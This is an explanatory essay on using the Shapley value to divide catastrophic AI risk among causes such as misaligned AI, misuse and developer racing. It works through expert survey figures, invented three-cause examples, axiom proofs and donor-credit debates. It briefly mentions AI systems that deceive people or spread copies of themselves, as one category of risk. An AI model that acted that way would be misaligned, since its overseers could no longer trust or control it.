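# Do the Shapley Axioms Fit the Attribution of Catastrophic Risk?

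## Dividing one catastrophic risk among several causes

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a total among the contributors who produced it. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 in cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players can gain by acting together. *Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008) lists economic and political models among its applications. Business partners can use it to split a profit, or neighbours to split a shared cost. Machine-learning researchers use it to credit a model's prediction to its input features, or a model's accuracy to its training examples (Liu, Lee et al., 2026, *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*).

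The total to be divided can also be a risk. People who set priorities for AI safety want to know how much of the probability of a catastrophe comes from systems that pursue the wrong goals, how much from people who misuse AI, and how much from developers who race one another. Such shares would let a government compare the causes on a single scale. The Shapley value yields them, and the usual argument for it is that no other rule satisfies the same four conditions, or axioms, together. But Shapley wrote the axioms for players dividing winnings. Causes of a catastrophe neither receive winnings nor bargain over them, so it is an open question whether the axioms suit them.

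### Expert estimates that do not add up

Published estimates of AI risk do not usually come as shares. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several anonymous rounds and can revise their answers after reading their peers' responses. The team recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and held three rounds between September and November 2025. The questions covered 24 domains of AI risk, from unfair discrimination to weapons. Experts rated severity only in domains they knew well, so each domain had 34 to 163 raters. For each domain they rated, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, looking ahead to September 2030.

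"Catastrophic" covered more than one million deaths, damage above 100 billion US dollars, and intangible harm on the scale of a civilization, such as a global collapse of democracy.

Under business as usual, where organizations and governments add no new safeguards specific to AI, the experts gave 18 of the 24 domains at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe within five years. Dangerous capabilities had the highest average, 21.5%. This domain covers AI systems that can, for example, deceive people, help design weapons or spread copies of themselves. Weapons and cyberattacks averaged 21.0%, power centralization 18.0%, and competitive dynamics, the study's term for racing, 16.6%.

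Eighteen domains each have at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, which adds up to at least 180%. These probabilities cannot be shares of one probability, because shares add up to the whole and no probability exceeds 100%. The sum is also too high in the study's more hopeful scenario, where experts assumed pragmatic and cost-effective mitigation but still gave each of the 24 domains at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, for a total of at least 120%.

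The experts made no mistake here. Each expert had to divide 100 points within each domain, and the points in one domain did not limit those in another. Catastrophes in two different domains could both happen before 2030, so the probabilities across domains can add up to more than 100%, just as the chances of heads on three coin tosses add up to 150%.

Experts could also count one catastrophe several times. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some domains overlap or interact, although their taxonomy required distinct labels. Their example is an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon, which plausibly belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Racing overlaps with even more domains. One expert on the panel raised the scores for competitive dynamics after concluding that "quite severe harm scenarios can be traced back to bad competitive dynamics", including through corner-cutting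 on safety and pressure to deploy. Another described governance failure as a direct cause of racing and unsafe deployment. If a developer, hurried by a rival, released a system that then worked against its makers and caused mass deaths, an expert could fairly count that event under racing, misalignment and dangerous capabilities.

The study therefore leaves the total unknown. If the averages are read as one consistent set of beliefs, the chance of at least one catastrophe is at least 21.5%, the chance in the riskiest domain, but the averages don't rule out a figure close to 100%. Eighteen independent risks of 10% would give about 85%, since the chance of escaping all of them is 0.9^18, or about 15%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this kind of inference because they did not ask for the joint probability and they expect catastrophic outcomes to be correlated.

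The size of the estimates is also open to doubt. The panelists were AI risk specialists with no track record as forecasters, and people who agree to answer such a survey may worry more than their colleagues do. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, though for a far stricter threshold of roughly 800 million deaths. Lower estimates would still overlap. If every domain were at 1%, the sum would be 24%, which looks harmless but would still count some events twice.

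Rescaling the figures does not solve the problem either. The three domains nearest to the causes named above are misalignment at about 17%, weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%, and racing at 16.6%. Dividing each by their sum gives 31%, 38% and 30%, which add up to 100% apart from rounding. But the original figures are the same whether every racing catastrophe is also a misalignment catastrophe or the two never coincide. The total risk and racing's contribution to it differ between these cases, so dividing the risk requires figures for the causes in combination as well as for each cause alone.

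### The risk function

Dividing the risk requires a table with one probability, p(S), for each set S of causes from the full list N. p(S) is an analyst's estimate of the probability of a catastrophe over a fixed period when the causes in S are present and the other causes in N are absent.

The entry for the empty set, p(∅), is the baseline risk: the probability of a catastrophe when none of the listed causes is present. Since no listed cause contributes to the baseline, the analyst subtracts it from every entry. The result is the risk function,

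v(S) = p(S) − p(∅),

which gives the risk above baseline in percentage points. It follows that v(∅) = 0. The amount to divide is v(N), the risk above baseline when all the causes are present together.

Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, started from a table of the same form, which he called the characteristic function. His v(S) is the amount a coalition S of players can be sure of winning, whatever the other players do. He also assumed that all players measure their gains on one scale and can transfer them to each other, as with money. A risk function uses the same arithmetic but interprets the values differently. Its common scale is percentage points of probability, and the causes outside S are absent, whereas in Shapley's games the players outside S still exist and may act against the coalition.

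"No racing" could mean one developer, several developers with an agreement on release dates, or a legal limit on speed, and each reading gives a different table. The number of entries also doubles with each added cause. Three causes need 8 entries, and the 24 domains of the Delphi study would need 2²⁴, or 16,777,216.

The study gives 24 numbers per scenario, but none of them belongs in such a table. The 16.6% for racing covers harm from racing in a world where the other 23 domains also continue as usual, so it is not the risk from racing alone. In the mitigation scenario, the figure for racing fell by 10 points, to 7%, but that scenario assumed efforts against AI risks in general, so the drop does not measure the effect of removing racing.

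From the risk function comes the quantity on which everything else rests. The marginal contribution of cause i to a set S that does not contain it is the rise in risk when i joins the set:

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S).

A cause has as many marginal contributions as there are sets of the other causes, and they can differ a great deal.

### A worked example with three causes

The following example has three causes, and all of its numbers are invented. They are not estimates of any real risk and owe nothing to the Delphi figures. The definitions of the causes do follow that study, whose domain descriptions appear on MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's website:

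- M, misaligned AI: systems that act against human goals, especially those of their designers or users.
- U, misuse: people who use AI to build weapons, mount cyberattacks or otherwise cause mass harm.
- R, racing between developers: competition for advantage that makes the release of unsafe systems more likely.

With v(MU) as shorthand for the risk when M and U are present and R is absent, the risk function is this:

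| Causes present | Risk above baseline, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| M | 4 |
| U | 2 |
| R | 0 |
| M and U | 6 |
| M and R | 10 |
| U and R | 4 |
| M, U and R | 15 |

Racing alone adds no risk, since a hurried release harms nobody on this scale if the systems are aligned and no one misuses them. When AI is misaligned, racing raises the risk from 4 points to 10, as if hurried developers had skipped the tests that would have caught the fault. Without racing, misaligned AI and misuse do not affect each other, so their joint risk is 6 points, the sum of 4 and 2. With all three causes present, the risk is 15 points above baseline.

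An obvious way to divide the 15 points is to credit each cause with the risk it creates alone. This gives M 4 points, U 2 and R 0, for a total of 6, which leaves 9 points unassigned.

The opposite approach starts from the full set and removes one cause at a time. The fall in risk when one cause goes and all the others stay is its leave-one-out effect:

- Without M, the risk drops from 15 to v(UR) = 4, an effect of 11.
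- Without U, it drops from 15 to v(MR) = 10, an effect of 5.
- Without R, it drops from 15 to v(MU) = 6, an effect of 9.

These effects sum to 25, which is 10 points more than there is to divide. The two methods also rank the causes differently. Misuse ranks above racing when each cause stands alone, but below it when each is removed in turn.

The reason lies in the parts of the risk that appear only when certain causes are present together, called joint terms here. The joint term is 10 − 4 − 0 = 6 points for misaligned AI and racing, 4 − 2 − 0 = 2 points for misuse and racing, and zero for misaligned AI and misuse. The risks from single causes and the joint terms of pairs add up to 4 + 2 + 6 + 2 = 14 points, so the last point appears only when all three causes are present.

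Crediting each cause only with what it does alone omits every joint term, which leaves 6 + 2 + 1 = 9 points unassigned. Summing the leave-one-out effects counts each joint term once for every cause involved in it, because removing any one of those causes eliminates the whole term. The 6-point and 2-point joint terms are therefore counted twice and the 1-point term three times, so the sum is 6 + (2 × 8) + (3 × 1) = 25, where the first 6 is the total for the causes acting alone.

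### The Shapley shares, step by step

Shapley described his solution as a probability model. The players, which here are the causes, arrive in random order, with all orders equally likely, and each gets credit for what it adds to those ahead of it. A cause's Shapley value is its average credit over all the orders.

Three causes have 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders. In the order M, U, R, misaligned AI comes first and adds 4 points to an empty set. Misuse comes second and raises the risk from 4 to 6, which adds 2. Racing comes last and raises it from 6 to 15, which adds 9. In the order R, M, U, racing arrives first and adds nothing, misaligned AI takes the risk from 0 to 10, and misuse adds the final 5. The six orders together give:

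| Order of arrival | M adds | U adds | R adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M, U, R | 4 | 2 | 9 | 15 |
| M, R, U | 4 | 5 | 6 | 15 |
| U, M, R | 4 | 2 | 9 | 15 |
| U, R, M | 11 | 2 | 2 | 15 |
| R, M, U | 10 | 5 | 0 | 15 |
| R, U, M | 11 | 4 | 0 | 15 |
| Sum over the orders | 44 | 20 | 26 | 90 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 7.33 | 3.33 | 4.33 | 15 |

Misaligned AI receives 44/6 ≈ 7.33 points, misuse 20/6 ≈ 3.33 and racing 26/6 ≈ 4.33. The exact shares sum to 15 because they are averages of rows that each sum to 15. Each row does so because its order takes the risk from 0 to its full value in three steps.

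The Shapley value uses the orders only for averaging. Misuse need not come before racing in the real world, and the causes need not occur in sequence at all.

A direct formula saves the trouble of listing orders, whose number grows even faster than the number of sets. For n causes, the Shapley value of cause i is

φᵢ(v) = Σ ( |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ),

where the sum runs over every set S of the other causes, the empty set included, and |S| is the number of causes in S. The sign "!" stands for the factorial, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 and 0! = 1. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the causes in S come before i: the causes ahead of i can line up in |S|! ways and those behind it in (n − |S| − 1)! ways, out of n! orders in all. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* has the same formula with the sum taken over the sets that already contain i.

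With three causes the weight is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S holds one cause and 1/3 when it holds two. For racing this gives

φ_R = (1/3 × 0) + (1/6 × 6) + (1/6 × 2) + (1/3 × 9) = 4.33,

where the four marginal contributions are those to the empty set, to M, to U, and to M and U together.

So racing receives more than misuse, although racing alone creates no risk. Shapley's own paper has a similar example about farming. A landlord owns a cornfield but does no work, and the peasants own no land, so neither side can produce a crop alone. With one landlord and one peasant, each adds the whole crop when arriving second and nothing when arriving first, so each receives half. Much of the risk in the example likewise depends on both racing and misaligned AI.

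For comparison, here are the three ways of assigning points to the causes:

| Cause | Risk alone | Leave-one-out effect | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, misaligned AI | 4 | 11 | 7.33 |
| U, misuse | 2 | 5 | 3.33 |
| R, racing | 0 | 9 | 4.33 |
| Sum | 6 | 25 | 15 |

In this example, every Shapley value lies between the other two figures for the same cause. If the other two causes stay as they are, a government that ended the race would reduce the risk by 9 points, the leave-one-out effect. Readers could easily mistake racing's Shapley value of 4.33 points for this reduction.

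### The four axioms

The Shapley value can be derived by averaging over orders, or by writing down conditions that any acceptable division should meet and finding which rules satisfy them. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, lists four conditions: efficiency, symmetry, the null player axiom and additivity. The Shapley value is the only rule that meets all four for every possible risk function. Other averages of marginal contributions, such as the Banzhaf value, violate at least one. Below, φᵢ(v) is the share that a rule assigns to cause i under the risk function v.

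Efficiency is the condition that the shares sum to the total risk above baseline:

Σ φᵢ(v) = v(N), with the sum over all causes i in N.

Efficiency here means that the shares add up to the total, not cost-effectiveness. In the example, the shares must sum to 15, which rules out using either the risk from each cause alone or the leave-one-out effects as the shares. The requirement sounds reasonable because a division that leaves part of the total unassigned, or assigns more than the total, hardly counts as a division.

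Symmetry concerns two causes, i and j, that make the same difference to every set of the others. Such causes receive equal shares:

if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S that contains neither i nor j, then φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v).

No two causes in the example behave identically in the risk function. Misaligned AI alone accounts for 4 points and misuse alone for 2, and racing differs from both. The axiom is appealing because nothing in the risk function gives a reason to favour one of two causes that behave identically in it. Shapley originally worded it a little differently, requiring that if someone relabels the causes, the shares move with the labels.

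The null player axiom covers a cause that never makes any difference. A cause whose marginal contribution is zero in every set receives a zero share:

if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, then φᵢ(v) = 0.

Racing is not a null player, even though v(R) = 0, because it adds 6 points once misaligned AI is present. The null player axiom would apply to a fourth cause, such as the colour of the developers' logos, if adding it to any of the eight combinations in the table left the risk unchanged. Few people would assign part of a catastrophe to something that never changes its probability. Many texts, including Shapley's, list only three axioms because they combine efficiency and the null player axiom into one condition, which requires the shares of any group that includes every relevant cause to sum to that group's risk.

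Additivity deals with two risk functions, v and w, for the same list of causes. Their sum is the table whose entry for each set S is v(S) + w(S). A rule is additive if its shares for the summed table equal the sums of its shares for the separate tables:

φᵢ(v + w) = φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(w) for every cause i.

Suppose one team of analysts draws up a table for engineered pandemics and another does so for all other catastrophes, and the entries of the two tables add up to those of the table for the whole risk. The additivity axiom guarantees that each cause gets the same share whether the teams divide the two risks separately and add the results or combine their tables first. This sounds reasonable because how analysts split up the tables should not change how much of the risk a cause accounts for. Liu and colleagues, like many writers on machine learning, instead use linearity, a slightly stronger condition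 under which multiplying every entry in the table by any number also multiplies every share by that number.

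## What the uniqueness theorem proves

Efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom allow any division of the 15 points in the example, even one that gives them all to racing, because none of the causes is a null player and no two are interchangeable. The proof uses additivity to reduce these possibilities to one. It writes the example's table as a sum of simpler tables, in each of which the other three axioms allow only one division. By additivity, each cause's share in the example must be the sum of its shares in those tables.

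### The proof

The simpler tables come from the joint terms. Write d(S) for the joint term of a set S, which for a single cause is just the risk from that cause alone:

d(S) = v(S) − Σ d(T), with the sum over all non-empty sets T inside S other than S itself.

In the example, the joint terms are d(M) = 4, d(U) = 2, d(MR) = 6, d(UR) = 2, d(MUR) = 1 and d(R) = d(MU) = 0. Conversely, v(S) is the sum of the joint terms of all subsets of S, including S itself. Any risk function therefore splits into joint terms in exactly one way.

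Each joint term has a table of its own, in which the risk equals the joint term when all members of the set are present and is zero otherwise. Five such tables add up to the example:

| Causes present | M term | U term | MR term | UR term | MUR term | Sum = v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| U | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M and U | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
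| M and R | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| U and R | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| M, U and R | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 15 |

In the column for misaligned AI and racing, misuse never changes the risk, so its share is zero by the null player axiom. Neither misaligned AI nor racing adds anything without the other, so they make the same difference to every set of the remaining causes and get equal shares by symmetry. The shares sum to 6 by efficiency, so each of the two gets 3. The same reasoning applies to every column, so each cause in a set T gets d(T)/|T|, where d(T) is the set's joint term and |T| is the number of causes in it.

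Additivity then requires that a cause's share of the whole table be the sum of its shares of the columns:

| Joint term | M gets | U gets | R gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| M (4 points) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| U (2 points) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| M and R (6 points) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| U and R (2 points) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| M, U and R (1 point) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Total | 7.33 | 3.33 | 4.33 |

These are the Shapley shares from the six orders. In general,

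φᵢ(v) = Σ d(T) / |T|, with the sum over all sets T that contain i.

Joint terms can also be negative. *Mathematical indices for the influence of risk factors*, which applies the Shapley value to factors that affect how lethal a disease is, has an example in which two factors score 3 each alone but 5 together, so their joint term is −1. The argument still works if the rule can divide tables with negative entries. An analyst who finds negative risk meaningless can instead add a joint term of 1 to the table, which raises the pair's score to 6. Each factor then adds 3 whether or not the other is present, so each gets 3. By additivity, that 3 is the factor's original share plus half of the added point, so the original shares are 2.5 each.

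The argument so far shows that at most one rule can satisfy the four axioms. The average over orders does satisfy them. The credits in each order sum to the total, so their averages do too. A null player adds zero in every order, so its average is zero. If two causes behave alike, swapping their places in an order swaps their credits, so their averages are equal. When two tables are added, each marginal contribution in the combined table is the sum of the corresponding contributions in the original two, so the averages also add.

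### Which tables the rule must cover

The proof requires the rule to divide tables that nobody believes as well as the one real risk. In one such table, misaligned AI and racing are dangerous only together. An analyst could reply that a rule for AI risk need not cover such cases.

Neyman's result leaves less room for this objection. His theorem requires the axioms to hold only for the original table, its subgames, and the tables made by adding and subtracting these, not for every conceivable game. A subgame is the original table with some causes ignored. All the columns above belong to this collection. For example, the column for misaligned AI and racing equals the table that ignores misuse, minus the table that counts only misaligned AI, minus the table that counts only racing.

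Uniqueness fails under some other restrictions. *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value* (Dubey, 1975) considers tables whose entries are all 0 or 1 and in which adding a player never turns a 1 into a 0. Such tables could describe a catastrophe that either certainly happens or certainly does not. Shapley's axioms do not single out one rule for these tables, because the sum of two of them usually contains a 2, so additivity rarely applies. Dubey recovered the Shapley value by changing one of the axioms.

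A different restriction matters more for risk estimates. Pintér (2015), in *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value*, notes that Shapley's axioms also fail to single out the Shapley value on strictly monotone tables, where every cause adds something to every set it joins. These tables have no null players, so the null player axiom never applies, and an equal split satisfies all four axioms. Analysts who believe that every cause on their list always adds at least a little risk, and who consider only such tables, can therefore accept the four axioms and still divide the total equally.

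### Dropping one axiom at a time

Each axiom does necessary work. For each one, there is a different rule that violates it and satisfies the other three:

| Axiom dropped | Rule | M | U | R | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Shapley value | 7.33 | 3.33 | 4.33 | 15 |
| Efficiency | Banzhaf value | 7.25 | 3.25 | 4.25 | 14.75 |
| Symmetry | One fixed order: R, then M, then U | 10 | 5 | 0 | 15 |
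| Null player | Half Shapley value, half equal split | 6.17 | 4.17 | 4.67 | 15 |
| Additivity | Equal split among causes that are not null | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |

The Banzhaf value divides one-cause and two-cause terms as the Shapley value does, but it gives each member of a three-cause term only a quarter of that term, so a quarter of a point in the example goes unassigned. The Banzhaf value is a semivalue, a family that Dubey, Neyman and Weber fully characterized in *Value Theory Without Efficiency* (1979). The Shapley value is the only efficient semivalue.

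With a fixed order, each joint term goes entirely to the member that arrives last. If racing comes first, misaligned AI second and misuse third, misaligned AI gets its own 4 points and the 6 it shares with racing, and misuse gets 2 + 2 + 1. Racing gets nothing, although removing it would lower the risk by 9 points. A rule can also average the shares from several orders with unequal weights, which makes it a random-order value. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem about these rules by the game theorist Robert Weber. If the condition that no share is negative when added causes never lower the total replaces symmetry, the rules that satisfy the axioms are exactly the random-order values. In the example, racing's share can be anything from 0 to 9 points, depending on the weights.

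The mixed rule keeps efficiency, symmetry and additivity because the Shapley value and the equal split both satisfy them. Its defect is that it gives irrelevant causes a share of the risk. If the colour of the developers' logos is added as a fourth cause, the equal split gives each cause 15/4 = 3.75 points, so the mixture assigns the logos 1.875 points of catastrophic risk. Van den Brink, Funaki and Ju (2013), in *Reconciling marginalism with egalitarianism*, studied such mixtures, in any proportion, as egalitarian Shapley values. *Null player neutrality in TU-games* (2026) weakens the null player axiom instead of deleting it, requiring that a null player's share depend only on the total, and the rules that remain also combine the Shapley value with the equal split.

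Without additivity, a rule can split the total equally among the causes that make any difference, which here gives them 5 points each. But under this rule, a cause's share can change when two separate risks are combined. Suppose one table holds only the 4 points that misaligned AI creates alone, and another only the 2 points from misuse. The rule gives each cause all the points in its own table. In the combined table of 6 points, each cause gets 3, so misuse gains a point merely because someone merged the tables.

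### Other routes to the same value

A reader who finds one of these alternatives appealing may want to reject the axiom it violates. Doing so is not always enough to avoid the Shapley value, because other sets of conditions also imply it.

Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, a working paper whose result appeared in a journal in 1985, kept efficiency and symmetry and replaced the other two axioms with strong monotonicity. Strong monotonicity requires that if one risk function replaces another and a cause's marginal contribution to every set rises or stays the same, the cause's share must not fall. If the marginal contributions all stay the same, the share must too, so a cause's share depends only on its own marginal contributions. Young's proof uses only this consequence of strong monotonicity.

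Pintér gave a new proof of Young's result, which moves through a chain of tables. Applied to racing in the example, it needs two extra tables, w and z:

| Causes present | v (the example) | w | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| U | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M and U | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| M and R | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| U and R | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| M, U and R | 15 | 11 | 7 |

All three causes are interchangeable in z, so symmetry and efficiency give each of them 7/3 points. Misuse makes the same marginal contributions in w as in z: 0 to the empty set, 2 to either other cause alone and 5 to both together. Its share of w is therefore also 7/3. Misaligned AI and racing are interchangeable in w, so they split the remaining 11 − 7/3 = 26/3 points and get 13/3 each. Racing makes the same marginal contributions in v as in w, namely 0, 6, 2 and 9, so its share of v is also 13/3 ≈ 4.33. This is its Shapley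 value, obtained without adding one table to another.

The equal split among non-null causes fails Young's condition, as the uniqueness theorem implies. It gives racing 5 points in v but only 3.67 in w, although racing makes the same marginal contributions in both.

Young thought the condition "seems only slightly stronger than the dummy axiom itself", his name for the null player axiom. It is more demanding than that when the question is about proportions. The total falls from 15 points in v to 11 in w, but racing keeps its 4.33 points, so its share rises from 29% to 39%. Someone who wants racing's points to shrink along with the total has a reason to reject Young's condition. However, Pintér proved that the condition also singles out the Shapley value on strictly monotone tables, where the original axioms do not. Analysts who accept strong monotonicity therefore can't defend an equal split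 on those tables by pointing to the absence of null players.

Casajus went further and removed both efficiency and additivity. Casajus (2014), in *The Shapley value without efficiency and additivity*, uses three conditions:

- The dummy player axiom: a cause that adds its stand-alone risk to every set, no more and no less, receives exactly that amount. A null player is the case where the amount is zero.
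- The gain-loss axiom: when the total risk does not change between two tables, one cause's share can rise only if another's falls.
- Differential marginality: if the gap between two causes' marginal contributions to every set of the others is the same in two tables, the gap between their shares is the same too.

Differential marginality replaces symmetry and additivity. *ESENSC* (2026), a paper on a faster alternative to Shapley-based explanations of machine-learning models, notes that those two axioms together imply differential marginality. The gain-loss axiom replaces efficiency. It does not by itself require shares to add up to the total, but the three conditions together do.

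In the example, suppose the 1-point joint term of all three causes disappears and each cause alone becomes a third of a point more dangerous. The total is still 15 points, and the Shapley shares do not change. But every Banzhaf value rises by 1/12 of a point, because each cause was credited with a quarter of the joint point and is now credited with a third of a point. This violates the gain-loss axiom, since no value falls. The leave-one-out effects also violate it, since each falls by two thirds of a point and none rises. Someone who prefers the leave-one-out effect because it predicts what a policy would achieve has no reason to object to this, and will find the gain-loss axiom as unconvincing as efficiency.

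Young's derivation gives someone who merely doubts that additivity is required another reason to accept the same shares. But no derivation can answer a case in which the shares of a combined risk *ought* to differ from the sum of the separate shares, because the Shapley value is additive whichever conditions are used to derive it. The same holds for the other three axioms. An example in which a null player deserves a positive share, or in which two causes that behave alike deserve different shares, counts against the Shapley value itself and not just against one list of axioms.

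### Fair division or the prospects of a role

Dubey and colleagues gave a reason for dropping efficiency that doesn't depend on examples like these. They called efficiency a natural requirement when a value is used for fair division, but when a value is used to describe the prospects of playing a particular role in a game, they saw a use for values that are not efficient.

In *Probabilistic values for games* (1988), Weber argues that players judging their own positions may each rely on private information, so there is "no reason to suppose" that their judgments will sum to what the group can earn. In *Subjectivity in the Valuation of Games* (1979), he compared adding them anyway to adding apples and oranges. He was criticizing the habit of rescaling voters' Banzhaf values to sum to one, which combines different people's subjective probabilities. Among the semivalues, he wrote, only the Shapley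 value arises from expectations that are consistent across the players.

In *A value for n-person games*, the 1953 paper that introduced the Shapley value, Shapley presented it as a way for players to evaluate the prospect of having to play a game. The value therefore does not belong entirely to fair division. Still, the three axioms he chose for evaluating games included efficiency.

Causes of a catastrophe have no prospects to evaluate, but the people deciding what to do about those causes do. They would ask how much risk racing would add, given their beliefs about which other causes will be present. In the example, a government certain that both misaligned AI and misuse will persist should answer 9 points. If it is certain of misaligned AI but gives misuse a 50% chance, the answer is 7.5, halfway between 6 and 9. If it expects neither, the answer is 0. All three answers follow from the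 same risk function, and none of them has to sum to 15 with the corresponding answers for the other causes.

The Shapley value also applies to this question, but its weights for racing fit only a government that thinks it equally likely that none, one or both of the other causes will be present. Few governments would reach that belief from evidence, and a government that already observes both causes has no use for it.

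"How much of the 15 points is due to racing?" is a different question. It takes the full set of causes as given and asks how to divide their joint result, so the parts must sum to the whole. A risk share in the ordinary sense, such as a slice of a chart showing where AI risk comes from, answers this question. The uniqueness theorem therefore applies directly to the chart if its reader accepts the other axioms. The theorem gives a government deciding whether to end the race no reason to prefer 4.33 to 9.

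## Efficiency: whether shares should add up to the total risk

A pie chart of the sources of AI risk needs shares that add up to the total, and the efficiency axiom guarantees that they do. Epidemiologists often publish figures without that guarantee. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* (Lee and Wu, 2023) discusses an example from the 2017 Global Burden of Disease study, an international effort to estimate what people die of and why. The study attributed 39.1% of deaths from oesophageal cancer to smoking, 31.8% to alcohol, 19.0% to a diet low in fruit, 18.6% to high body mass index and 7.3% to chewing tobacco. These add up to 115.8%, before counting any other cause. Each percentage is a leave-one-out effect, meaning the proportion of deaths that would not occur if that one exposure disappeared, so a death that required both smoking and alcohol counts twice.

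Leave-one-out effects can also add up to too little. In *Shapley values*, an essay for the effective altruism movement, Sempere (2019) imagines ten people who each replicate GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, and release it to the public. The first release does all the damage, which he sets at 10 million units. If any one of the ten had held back, the other nine would have caused the same damage, so every leave-one-out effect is zero. The Shapley value assigns each person 1 million units. Similarly, if several real developers were about to release equally dangerous systems, each could truthfully say that its own restraint would change nothing, and a chart of leave-one-out effects would attribute none of the large total risk to any of them.

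### Two donors and three projects

Sempere also argues that counting the same result twice leads people to worse decisions. In an example he credits to another forum user, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each to give away. Project P costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of good. Projects Q and R cost $1,000 each and produce 10 units each.

| What they fund | Total good | Leave-one-out effect of each donor | Sum of the effects | Shapley value of each donor |
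|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fund P | 15 | 15 | 30 | 7.5 |
| Alice funds Q, Bob funds R | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

P needs both donations, so Alice and Bob each have a leave-one-out effect of 15 units there. If both maximize their leave-one-out effect, they choose P and produce 15 units. If both maximize their Shapley value, they choose Q and R and produce 20. The gap widens with more people. If twenty people are all indispensable to a project worth 100 units, each has a leave-one-out effect of 100. By that measure, each would join the project rather than produce 10 units alone, although they would produce 200 in total by working alone. Sempere concluded, from what he called an informal proof, that people who each maximize their Shapley value per dollar also maximize the total.

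The philosopher Toby Ord objected in a comment that Sempere reprinted in a sequel, *Shapley Values II* (2020). Suppose Bob has already paid his $1,000 to P. Alice can now complete P, which creates 15 units, or fund Q, which creates 10. If she compares her share of P, 7.5, with her share of Q, 10, she funds Q and the world loses 5 units. Ord proposed applying the Shapley value only to people whose decisions are still open and treating everyone else's decisions as part of the environment. This excludes Bob from the calculation, so Alice's Shapley value for completing P is the full 15.

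The error in Ord's case comes more from the table of coalition values than from the averaging. If Bob's money is already in P, it achieves nothing without Alice, while Alice without Bob could still produce 10 units through Q. Alice's share for completing P is then the average of 10 and 15, or 12.5, which is more than the 10 she would get for funding Q. Sempere instead objected that Ord's rule would reward people for committing early, since Bob could lock in a gift to his favourite charity and so draw Alice's money there too.

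Leave-one-out reasoning doesn't have to end in P either. If Bob is going to fund R, then Alice's $1,000 achieves nothing in P and 10 units in Q. P is her better choice only if she thinks the chance that Bob funds P is above two thirds. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) defends leave-one-out credit along these lines and argues that apparent counterexamples disappear once people work out what others would do. Its main argument against shares comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Four rescuers can save a hundred people, but only if all four take part, and one of them could save fifty others alone. If the four split the credit equally, that rescuer is credited with 25 lives for joining and 50 for leaving, so she leaves, and fifty more people die than necessary.

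Parfit's case is a counterexample to equal division but not to the Shapley value. Sempere assigns a value of 100 lives to all four rescuers together and 50 to any smaller group that includes the rescuer who could leave. That rescuer adds 100 lives when she arrives last, which happens in a quarter of the possible orders, and 50 otherwise. Her Shapley value is therefore 62.5, more than the 50 she would get for leaving.

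A case with costs is harder for Sempere. The forum user Davidmanheim (2023), in *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, called the Shapley value "indisputably correct" for cooperation. He imagined three teams working on a vaccine, each with an independent 50% chance of success. Each team has a 12.5% chance of being the only one to succeed, so the three leave-one-out effects add up to 37.5% of the vaccine's value, although the chance of at least one vaccine is 87.5%. A funder who relied on the leave-one-out effects might support none of the teams.

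In the comments, tobycrisford gave the vaccine a value of 8 and each team a cost of 2. The expected gain after costs is 2 with one team, 2 with two teams and 1 with three. With three teams, each has a Shapley value of 1/3 after costs (as corrected by another commenter). Since this is positive, all three go ahead, and the total gain falls to 1. A group that compared the totals would have stopped at one or two teams. If the costs already reflect what the money could do elsewhere, this is a counterexample to Sempere's informal proof.

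Another commenter, MichaelStJules, pointed out that Shapley values always sum to the total. Anyone who wants the largest total can therefore look only at the total, and anyone who maximizes only their own share will sometimes do worse. Davidmanheim agreed that "Shapley values are the wrong tool" and edited his post. But he did not think the advice to estimate counterfactuals better helped, because it does not tell people how to cooperate.

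This exchange is a reason not to use shares to choose actions, but it doesn't undermine efficiency as a rule for accounting for risk. A commenter on the 2026 essay made the same distinction. Still, people who read a chart of shares will draw conclusions about what would reduce the risk, so it matters how much they can learn from the shares about how the causes work.

### The same shares for opposite structures

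Conjunctive causes produce the catastrophe only together, while redundant causes each suffice alone. Take three causes and a total risk of 12 points above baseline, and suppose that the catastrophe needs all three causes, or any two of them, or any one:

| The catastrophe needs | Risk with one cause | Risk with two | Risk with three | Shapley value of each | Leave-one-out effect of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
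| All three causes | 0 | 0 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Any two causes | 0 | 12 | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| Any one cause | 12 | 12 | 12 | 4 | 0 |

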